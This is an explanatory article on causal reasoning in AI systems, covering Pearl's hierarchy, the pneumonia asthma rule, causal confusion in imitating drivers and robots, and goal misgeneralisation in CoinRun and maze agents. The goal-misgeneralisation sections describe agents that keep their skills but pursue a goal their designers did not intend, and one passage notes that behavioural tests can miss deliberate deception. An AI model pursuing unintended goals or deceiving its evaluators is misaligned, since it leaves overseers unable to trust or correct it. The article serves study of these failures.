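# Causal understanding in AI systems: how they come to model their world and other minds, and what this means for safe behaviour

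## Correlation, intervention and what it means to have a causal model

Causal understanding in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the ability to represent what affects what, and so to predict what will happen if somebody acts. It goes beyond predicting which things usually occur together. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing its needle down does not cause one. Statisticians and philosophers worked on this difference long before computer scientists did. It matters for AI because developers fit most current systems to records of what has already happened, then use them to make or guide decisions about what to do next.

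Most of these systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions built from layers of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts a network's numerical settings in small steps to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. The network's activations, or internal activity, are the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers usually train it further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers. An agent trained by reward acts in an environment and receives a score, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Its training data therefore include the results of its own actions, unlike a set of old records.

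### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reuses one of its datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. One of the methods tested in the project produced readable if-then rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

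Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, so the rule looked absurd. But the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than everyone else. (The doctors also suspected that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the same episode.)

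A hypothetical example shows what would have gone wrong. A hospital treats 1,000 patients with asthma and 1,000 without. The asthma patients get intensive care and 5% of them die, but 20% would die without it. The other patients get ordinary care and 10% of them die. The hospital's records then contain 50 deaths in the asthma group and 100 in the other group, so a model that fits those records perfectly will rate the asthma patients as safer. If the hospital uses the model to decide who gets a bed, it will send asthma patients home. Without intensive care, 200 in every 1,000 will die instead of 50.

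The model correctly predicted that 5% of asthma patients die when treated as this hospital treats them. But the decision depended on how many would die if the hospital withheld intensive care. That figure, 20%, appears nowhere in the records because the hospital never withheld it, and records from a million more of its patients wouldn't supply it either. Statisticians call such records observational data, meaning that they were collected without anyone changing the system to see the effect.

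The project's most accurate candidates were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived.) The researchers still rejected the networks. They reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too, and although that fault could be repaired, nobody could read off what other faults of the same kind the networks contained. The worry was reasonable. Two decades later Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate model that people can still read term by term. They found the asthma pattern again, plus two that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. They suspect that these patients, too,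 did better because they received earlier and more aggressive care. As its makers acknowledge, the new model was not causal just because it was readable, but people who already knew some medicine could spot the terms that made no causal sense.

In the invented example, somebody would notice the mistake, because the patients whom the model rated safest would start dying at four times the predicted rate. Hospitals can't count on a harmful model making such visible errors. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects, and keeps it for the patients with the longest predicted survival. The centre's model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die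 sooner, so they lose the treatment, but their tumours are also the ones that respond better to radiotherapy. The centre ends up treating the patients who gain least from it, while the others die even sooner than before. This widens the gap between the two groups, so the model still separates survivors from non-survivors as well as it did before. The paper proves, for a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient feature, that a sizeable class of models does harm in this way while still scoring well. In the same setting, a model whose predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after the hospital adopts it is useless for the treatment decision, because adopting it can't have changed the outcomes.

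### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a full mathematical treatment of these levels.

- Seeing: P(Y = y | X = x), the probability that Y has the value y among the cases where X happens to have the value x. What does a symptom tell a doctor about the disease?
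- Doing: P(Y = y | do(X = x)), the probability that Y has the value y if somebody sets X to x from outside. If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?
- Imagining otherwise: the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X and Y in fact had other values. I took the aspirin and the headache went; would it have gone anyway? This is a counterfactual.

The expression do(X = x) denotes an intervention that sets X to x in a structural causal model. Such a model has one equation per variable, giving its value in terms of the variables that directly affect it and some outside factors, together with a probability distribution over the outside factors. The intervention replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Whatever used to determine X no longer does, so any change in Y must have come through X.

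Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a made-up drug. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. High blood pressure occurs only in resistant patients, and doctors tend to give the drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everybody else. In the records, 74% of the people who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who didn't. But if a health official made everyone take it, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. So the drug appears to raise survival by 42 percentage points, but giving it to everyone would lower survival by 15 points compared with giving it to nobody. Resistance is a confounder, a common cause of taking the drug and of surviving, which makes the two go together whatever the drug itself does.

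At the third level, the same drug looks different again. Only about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it, while roughly 89% of those who survived without it would have died on it. So the doctors were choosing their patients well, even though giving the drug to everyone would be disastrous.

No experiment can measure those last figures directly, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. Another example in *On Pearl's Hierarchy* shows how large a difference experiments can miss. One drug does nothing, while another saves the half of patients who would have died without it and kills the half who would have lived. In a randomised trial of either drug, 50% of patients survive with it and 50% survive without it. But a patient who died after taking the first drug would have died anyway, whereas one who died after taking the second would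 have lived without it.

Often nobody knows the equations. A causal graph records less: it has a dot for each variable and an arrow from A to B wherever A appears in the equation for B. For the pneumonia patients there is an arrow from asthma (A) to intensive care (C), one from intensive care to death (D), and one from asthma to death. The graph splits the joint probability into one factor per variable, each depending only on the variables with arrows into it:

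P(A, C, D) = P(A) × P(C | A) × P(D | A, C)

Setting C from outside removes the factor for C and keeps the others. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses this rule to define a causal Bayesian network. If the hospital withholds intensive care from everyone (C = 0), the formula becomes P(A) × P(D | A, C = 0). It no longer includes P(C | A), which described the hospital's old habit of rushing asthma patients to intensive care. With the right graph, the analyst can see that the decision depends on the death rate of asthma patients without intensive care, but the graph doesn't supply the missing data on those patients.

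A causal model, in the sense that matters for AI, is any description of which variables affect which, and how strongly, that predicts the results of interventions. It may be a set of equations or a graph with probabilities attached. In a neural network, it would have to be encoded in the learned parameters, in a form that nobody chose.

### Data that leave the cause open

Even perfect, unlimited records of two variables may not show whether one causes the other, or which is the cause. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, equally often, and agree 90% of the time. X could be a fair coin toss that Y copies with 10% errors, as a lamp with a loose wire follows its switch. Y could instead be the coin toss that X copies with 10% errors, as a lamp is usually on when somebody is in the room. Or both could copy a hidden third coin, X exactly and Y with 10% errors. In all three cases, both variables are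 1 in 45% of the records, both are 0 in 45%, and each kind of disagreement occurs in 5%.

| What produced the records | P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | P(X = 1 given do(Y = 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden coin causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the last two columns differ. Turning on the switch lights the lamp nine times out of ten, while turning on the lamp does not bring anybody into the room. A system that had seen only pairs of zeros and ones could predict Y from X as well as anyone and still be unable to tell which result it would get if it set X itself.

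Measuring more variables doesn't always reveal which way causation runs. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y with the reverse chain, from Y through Z to X. With suitable error rates, both chains produce exactly the same statistics over all three variables. But with 10% errors at each link, the probability that Y = 1 when X is set to 1 is 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the second. The usual way to tell the chains apart is to run the experiment, setting X by a coin toss and observing Y. The alternative is to use outside knowledge, such as that switches control lamps or that causes come before their effects.

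### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove, makes this general. For almost any system of causes, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. Complete statistics on which variables occur together do not determine the effect of every intervention, and the results of every possible experiment do not determine every counterfactual. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random, from any smooth distribution over such systems, has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the first and second levels, but there are some between the second and third. For example, if Y copies X without error, observations and experiments together determine the counterfactuals as well.

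For two separate reasons, the theorem doesn't show that AI systems trained on data cannot learn about causes, although people sometimes take it to. Fokoué (2026), for example, argues in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that any system which learns only from observational data is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", and counts virtually all current language models among them.

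First, the theorem concerns what data determine *without further assumptions*. It compares all the systems of causes that fit the data and treats none of them as more likely than another. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a note that it is not a general impossibility result, and that some of the most celebrated work in their field shows how to infer causes from observations using modest assumptions. Every learning method favours some explanations over others when the data allow several, and this inductive bias could in principle serve as such an assumption. The theorem doesn't settle whether a given network's bias favours the true causes. In the pneumonia models it evidently didn't, or not strongly enough.

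The other reason is that a system can learn passively from data that are not observational, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. The results of a drug trial are still evidence about an intervention when somebody reads the paper instead of running the trial. The text that language models learn from is full of trials, recipes, repair manuals and logs of programmers changing one line and reporting what broke. For the two variables above, one sentence reporting that someone set X to 1 a thousand times, and that Y followed in nine hundred of them, rules out two of the three rows of the table, which unlimited observational records could not do. Lampinen and colleagues contrast this with a passage in which Pearl argues that a system that optimises any property of observed data stays on the first level.

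None of this shows that language models *have* learned causes. Lampinen and colleagues note that confounding remains a problem for passive learners, and that learning by acting is often more effective. A model might also learn sentences about interventions without learning anything that carries over to a new case, which is roughly the view of those who think language models only repeat causal talk. We can't tell from the theorem which of these possibilities is true, so somebody has to examine the systems.

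### How to tell whether a system has a causal model

Researchers study causal understanding in AI systems by changing a system's conditions and watching how it behaves, by examining and altering the network's internal workings, and in some cases by mathematical proof.

A behavioural test works if the change separates the real cause from anything else the system might be relying on. For the pneumonia model, a tester could use patients from a second hospital that gives asthma patients ordinary care. A model that had learned "asthma means safe" would still predict 5% deaths where 20% occur. A model with the right causal structure would revise its estimate if given information about the different treatment. This kind of difference between training conditions and conditions of use is called a distribution shift. Failure under a well-chosen shift is strong evidence that the system relied on the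 wrong thing. Success is weaker evidence, because it rules out only the shortcuts that the tester thought to separate, and the system may have others. This is part of the case for examining a system's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey, makes that case on the grounds that behavioural safety tests can miss some serious failures, including deliberate deception.

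The simplest tool for examining a network's internals is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's activations. If a probe can recover an object's position from a middle layer, for example, then that layer contains information about the position. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the problems with drawing further conclusions from a probe's success. A score of 87.8% is hard to interpret without a comparison, since probes recover a surprising amount even from networks with random weights. A powerful probe may also memorise the answers itself. One check is to train the probe on the same inputs with randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract its score on these from its score on the real labels. The difference tends to be large for simple linear probes and small for more complex ones.

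Even if a probe scores well on every check, the network may not *use the information* the probe finds. Belinkov describes experiments in which a probe found a property of a sentence in a network's activations, even though the training task gave the network no reason to track that property. *What do your logits know?* (2026) takes it as settled that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether it is causally used. This is the same difference between seeing and doing, applied to the network itself. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), probes also suit belief-like states, but it is not obvious how to extend them to goals, which are often what a safety researcher most wants to find.

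Researchers also intervene by editing the network's internal activity. In the standard method, activation patching, they run the network on one input and save part of its activity. They then run it on a second input that differs in some controlled way, paste in the saved activity, and see whether the output changes to match the first. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, a case is convincing when pasting the activity in restores the behaviour, deleting it destroys the behaviour, putting a simpler mechanism in its place preserves the behaviour, and these results hold on examples that weren't used to find them. A single successful edit is much weaker evidence, because the pasted activity may carry several correlated quantities at once, or the network may have more than one mechanism for the same job.

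Edits can also push the network into states that it never reaches in normal operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show why with a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activity for some category fills a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the edge point (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of the edge point (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They find that three popular editing methods also produce unnatural states in practice. This is often harmless because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. But an unnatural state can also activate pathways that are normally inactive, and these can produce the output the researcher was hoping for. The edit then appears to confirm a mechanism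 that the network doesn't normally use.

Even a successful edit reveals only causes inside the network, and doesn't by itself show that the network has learned about causes in the world. If a neural network were trained on the pneumonia records, a probe would very likely find "has asthma" in its activations, and switching that activity on would very likely lower the predicted risk of death. Together, these results would show that the network represents asthma and uses it in its predictions. But the network would still mispredict what happens when a hospital sends an asthma patient home. The term "world model" needs the same caution, because some researchers use it for a network's representation of the present state of its surroundings and others for its representation of what actions would do to them. Finding evidence of the second requires testing predictions about actions.

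A proof, by contrast, covers every system that meets its conditions, including systems that nobody has built yet. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent which does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Such a proof doesn't require probing the agent or guessing which shortcut to test for. But to find out whether a particular agent meets the conditions, we still have to observe its behaviour.

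## An imitating driver and a game agent that followed the wrong cue

Unlike the pneumonia model, which could only advise a hospital, a driving program or game-playing agent acts on what it has learned, so relying on a wrong cue directly affects its behaviour. Two studies, from 2019 and 2021, supplied the standard examples. Their networks are tiny by today's standards and are weak evidence of what AI can now do, but the same mistakes still occur in much larger systems.

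### The driver and the brake light

The simplest way to teach a machine a skill is to record an expert and train a network to predict the expert's actions from what the expert could see. Researchers call this behavioural cloning, and it is the basic form of imitation learning. To show how it can fail, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two networks learning to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the network that sees the dashboard drives worse on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

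An invented example shows why the recordings don't expose the mistake. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and ten stops, the driver brakes for 20 frames at each stop, and the light follows the brake pedal one frame late. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in two frames per stop, the first frame of braking and the first frame after the driver lets go, so it is right in 980 of the 1,000 frames. But when the rule controls the car, the light is off at the start, so the rule never brakes and the light never comes on.

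The light comes on because the driver braked a moment ago. It is correlated with braking now because whatever made the driver brake, say a pedestrian, is usually still in the road. The previous moment is therefore a confounder of the light and the present action. (*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the same example with the hazard itself as the hidden common cause.) Switching the light on by hand would not change what the human driver does. De Haan and colleagues call this error causal misidentification, or causal confusion. The learner relies on something correlated with the right action instead of what makes the action right. Imitators are especially prone to it because they create their own distribution shift, as control of the light passes from the expert's actions during the recordings to the imitator's actions afterwards.

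The driving example was an illustration. For their experiments, de Haan and colleagues added the equivalent of a brake light to five standard tasks: the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, and a simulated hopping robot. In the Atari games, they printed a number on the screen that showed the previous action. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the added information. The networks that had it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did, although their error on held-out demonstrations was close to zero. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse, so a developer who chose between the two networks by the usual check, accuracy on unseen recordings, would have picked the worse player.

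De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in driving results that Dequan Wang and colleagues had published. Wang's networks drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with or without a record of the car's own recent positions. The record improved their predictions of held-out driving, lowering perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834. But when they drove in the game, the networks with the record covered little more than half the distance of those without it (145 against 269 in the study's units). They also needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts vary widely, and these figures alone don't prove that the networks were copying their own last move. But ordinary overfitting would have worsened the held-out predictions too.

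### Choosing among many possible causes

Statistical analysis of the recordings couldn't identify the right cue. In the valley task, a standard method measures how much information each observed quantity adds about the expert's action once the previous moment is known. The two quantities that the expert used added 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the misleading one added 0.027. By this measure, none of the three appeared to be a cause. The method fails here because the car's previous state fully determines its present one, so the present state adds no new information.

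So de Haan and colleagues made the learner run experiments. If an observation has *n* components, and each may or may not influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. They trained one network to cover all of them by hiding a random subset of the components each time and telling the network which ones it could see. The network was in effect 2ⁿ policies, or rules for choosing actions. To find the policy that uses only the real causes, they used one of two kinds of test. When an expert was available, they picked the situations where the policies disagreed most and asked the expert what to do. Otherwise, they let different policies act and recorded the total score of each run. They then used a simple regression to estimate how much each component helped, and concentrated on the more promising combinations.

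On the valley car and the hopper, a few tens of trial runs brought the score close to that of a network that never received the misleading cue, and the method identified the correct causes. Expert queries brought the score only part of the way there. But DAgger, an established method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries on the valley car and tens of thousands on the hopper to reach similar scores.

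The Atari games were harder. A screen image has no ready-made components, so another network first had to compress it into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat. Trial runs then helped in all three games, but expert queries didn't work. The remedy also assumes that no component mixes a real cause with a nuisance. When the researchers mixed the valley car's variables together, its score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The learner also still needs an expert or a trustworthy score to choose between the candidates.

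### The agent that ran past the coin

Training by reward, like imitation, may fail to expose a false cue, even though the agent tries out its own actions and sees the results. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced to test how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and obstacles and monsters stand in between. Agents are rewarded only for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, until the agents reliably reached the coin. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and monsters, but they generally ignored the coin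 and went to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often, so success rates need a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, and Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's better dodging could account for the difference. Langosco and colleagues used a stricter baseline, calculating how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents hit it somewhat more often than that, so they may have been slightly drawn to it.

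This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. A system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one intended in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, contrast this with a system losing its skills. They describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. When they turned its picture upside down, the agent got stuck and scored about zero. When they replaced the guide with one that took the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it round the course and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own score.

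The reward in CoinRun was specified correctly, since agents received it only for getting the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the game to make the point that a developer can specify a goal perfectly and still get an agent that pursues a different one.

### Ignorance of a cause, or a different goal?

The agent may never have learned that the coin brings the reward, or it may have learned this but pursued something else. Langosco and colleagues ran two tests to investigate. Their agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come and so guided the actor's training. In one test, they showed the critic 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference anywhere, which suggests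 the critic had not learned that the reward depended on the coin.

In the other test, they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so an actor that agreed with the critic would have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. "Get to the wall" describes the critic, "go right" describes the actor, and "get the coin" describes neither. This is evidence against the view that the agent knew what the coin was worth but preferred something else. It also casts doubt on whether the agent had a single goal that all its parts were working towards.

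Neither test reveals whether the network encoded the coin's position without using it, though a probe could look for that. Shah and colleagues suggest a looser, behavioural criterion, which counts a model as capable of a task if a little extra training makes it do the task well. Armstrong and colleagues gave their agent a further 100,000 steps, a two-thousandth of the original training, with an estimated reward that tracked the coin. Its success rate rose from about 59% to 71.70%, which is far from perfect but suggests that the agent could already do most of what fetching a coin requires. On this evidence, its main failing was that it had not learned what caused its reward.

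A better predictor wouldn't have solved the problem. In every training level the coin lay by the end wall, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward at the same moment. Even perfect predictions of every frame and reward in those levels wouldn't distinguish the two goals, just as unlimited data on two variables can fail to show which causes the other. Shah and colleagues make the general point that when two versions of a network do equally well on the training data, inductive bias and chance determine which one training produces. CoinRun is a clearer example of this than the brake light, because a driving model that relies on the light gets the first frame of every stop wrong.

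Acting didn't help the agent tell the two goals apart either, because that would have required moving the coin, which only the designers could do.

### How often the coin has to move

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. The rate needed varies between games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried lower rates and other games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mice went to the corner wherever the cheese was, until about 10% of the levels had the cheese somewhere else. In a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough.

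They also prove that rare exceptions may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal. If each level is scored from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training stops near the best possible score, and if it stops within 0.01 of that score, it may produce this agent. The proof shows that this can happen, but whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias.

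Their remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy, and an opponent program keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is greatest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the opponent picks levels with the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it is no longer a good strategy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent close to the best on this measure is also close to the best on any mixture of the available levels, however rare the levels that expose the mistake were at the start. In the corner maze, every version of the method they tested worked when 1% of levels were exceptions. The strongest version worked in all three of their games at every nonzero rate they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

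But that version calculated the best possible score for each level exactly, which is seldom possible outside a toy game. When the opponent had to estimate it from the best score so far, the method did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys to open chests. The agent rarely reached a high score in the levels that mattered, so the opponent's estimates for those levels were too low. The opponent also can't help if it can't find or build any level where the goals call for different behaviour. And the method assumes that the reward is correct in those odd levels, where a designer is least likely to have checked it.

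Armstrong and colleagues asked a person instead. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and received no reward there. An algorithm compared the new images with the old rewards and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one matching the coin and one matching the right-hand end. It could then show a person a typical picture for each, and a single choice was enough to decide between them. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, without asking, got the coin in 65.42% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily tell how well it would work beyond this game. Like the approach of de Haan and colleagues, it keeps several explanations of the training data and then uses a small amount of new information to choose between them.

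### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn largely by imitation, and they also show causal confusion. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that pack a fast-food order. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one burger and then the fries, so a single burger on the table became the cue for fries. When the researchers started a test with only one burger, the models acted as if they had already packed the other. In a kitchen example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands next to a bowl during training, and the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

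A robot model can learn to respond to visual cues instead of its instructions. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, further trained π0, a general-purpose robot model, on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When the robot was told to do the second task but was filmed from the first position, it did the first task. Three other models, trained on a collection of more than a million robot episodes, picked up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. The can and the spoon came from different parts of the collection, and something about the test scene evidently had more influence than the instruction.

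Xing and colleagues trace this to how researchers build such collections, by joining many small datasets that each come from one laboratory with its own cameras and its own few tasks. They measure the link between viewpoint and task on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). For two equally weighted datasets with nothing in common, it comes to

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1, so a model can ignore the instruction and lose nothing. With four equally common viewpoints and four tasks in each, C is 8 and the link drops to a third. Overlap between the datasets weakens it further, because the same viewpoint then goes with different tasks. More data of the old kind wouldn't do this. Where new recordings are impractical, they found that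 carefully chosen alterations to the existing data also reduced the problem, in simulation and on real robots.

Standard tests can miss this failure. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model that never saw instructions, in training or in testing, succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, averaged over 24 household tasks. The same kind of model with instructions succeeded in 47.8%. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the image alone was usually enough to identify the task. A score of 47.8% on such a test is therefore very weak evidence that a robot understands instructions.

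### Language models and goals left over from earlier training

In an early language-model case, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Gopher asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it still asked one when there were none. Given "6 + 2", it asked what 6 was, although its instructions told it to answer once it knew all the values. All ten examples fitted "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask something, then answer" equally well. A present-day model would be unlikely to make this mistake, but it is still just as easy to write examples that leave the goal ambiguous.

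Today's language models also go through several stages of training with different aims, which raises the question of what happens to a goal learned in an earlier stage. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, cite recent experiments in which further training on a new objective made language models behave in unexpected and often worrying ways. To find out when this happens, they trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape. They trained most of the agents on one object and then on another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between.

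The agents chose consistently enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour, but in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. So the bias can differ between set-ups. Agents also kept values from the first stage through the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them.

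Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value, an object is worth the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until the sum reaches a target. In a simplified version, the target is 4 and all feature values change equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red 2 and cross 2. A red ring then starts at 2, the value of red, so training on it adds 1 each to red and ring, bringing red to 3 and ring to 1. The cross stays at 2. Offered a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent will favour the cross, although its latest training rewarded only rings.

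The full model has 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents (the 108 and others trained with distracting objects present). When it was fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. It did clearly better than a version that considered only the last stage, but a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. These results come from one type of network in one type of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. Whether the values of a large language model add up in the same way is an open question.

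## Proofs that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a model of its world

The imitating driver and the CoinRun agent failed when a change in their surroundings separated the right cue from the wrong one. Theorists have asked what an agent would need to know to do well through every such change. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that an older result, the good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970), counts even a controller that does the same thing in every situation as a model. The theorem therefore shows less than people often suggest when they quote it as proof that any good controller of a system must contain a model of that system. Two newer theorems, both by researchers at Google DeepMind, require more of the agent and support a firmer conclusion.

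The first proof, by Richens and Everitt, considers an agent that knows how its environment is about to change and then makes one decision. They prove that if the agent's regret stays low under a large enough set of changes, an outsider can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions.

### Recovering a causal model from guesses

A small example, with probabilities adapted from a case in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), shows the central step of the proof. An agent guesses whether Y will be 0 or 1 and scores a point if it is right. A tester wants to know whether another variable, X, affects Y. The tester can't observe X or Y, but can announce changes to the environment and watch how the agent's guess responds. The tester first announces a lottery in which somebody will set X to 1 with probability q, and will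 otherwise set Y to 0.

We write p for the unknown probability P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). Under the lottery, Y is 1 with probability qp, so the best guess is 0 when qp is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above. The tester raises q in small steps, and the guess changes from 0 to 1 at q = 0.714. At that point qp = 0.5, so p = 0.5 / 0.714 ≈ 0.7.

The tester then repeats the procedure with do(X = 0). Y is now usually 0, so the lottery's other outcome has to set Y to 1, and the guess flips where q × P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5. A flip at q = 0.556 means that Y is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. Setting X to 1 instead of 0 therefore raises the probability of Y = 1 from 0.1 to 0.7.

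With more variables, the proof holds all but one of them fixed, so that the remaining one depends only on its direct causes. It starts with the variables that directly determine the payoff and works back through their causes, reusing the probabilities already found. If the agent is optimal, this recovers the full causal graph, with its probabilities, for every variable that affects the payoff, including those the agent never observes.

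Real agents are not optimal, so the flip comes a little early or late. Suppose p is 0.7 and the agent's expected score may fall up to 0.02 short of the best possible. Its guess could then flip anywhere between q = 0.700 and q = 0.729, and the tester's estimate of p would lie between 0.686 and 0.714. If the shortfall doubles to 0.04, the range of estimates roughly doubles, to between 0.673 and 0.729. Richens and Everitt prove in general that the error grows linearly with this shortfall, or regret, as long as the regret is small. Weak causal links are the first to become undetectable. If changing X only moved the probability from 0.70 to 0.71, the tester might not detect any effect from this agent's guesses. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and it recovered causal structure from the decisions of imperfect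 agents.

Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can use it to work out a low-regret policy for any payoff that depends on the same variables. An agent that copes with every change while pursuing one payoff therefore has enough information, in principle, to pursue any other payoff in that environment. Richens and Everitt suggest, more speculatively, that this might help explain how training on a narrow objective can produce broad abilities.

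### What the first theorem assumes

The set of changes has to be very large. It includes every intervention that alters a variable by a fixed rule, without regard to the other variables, such as setting it to a chosen value or moving an object three steps to the left. It also includes every way of choosing among such interventions at random. The agent must do well when these interventions affect any variable in the environment, including those it cannot see.

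The agent also knows which change has occurred, and this makes its task easier. The theorem still applies to agents that do well without this information, because they would do just as well if they received it and ignored it.

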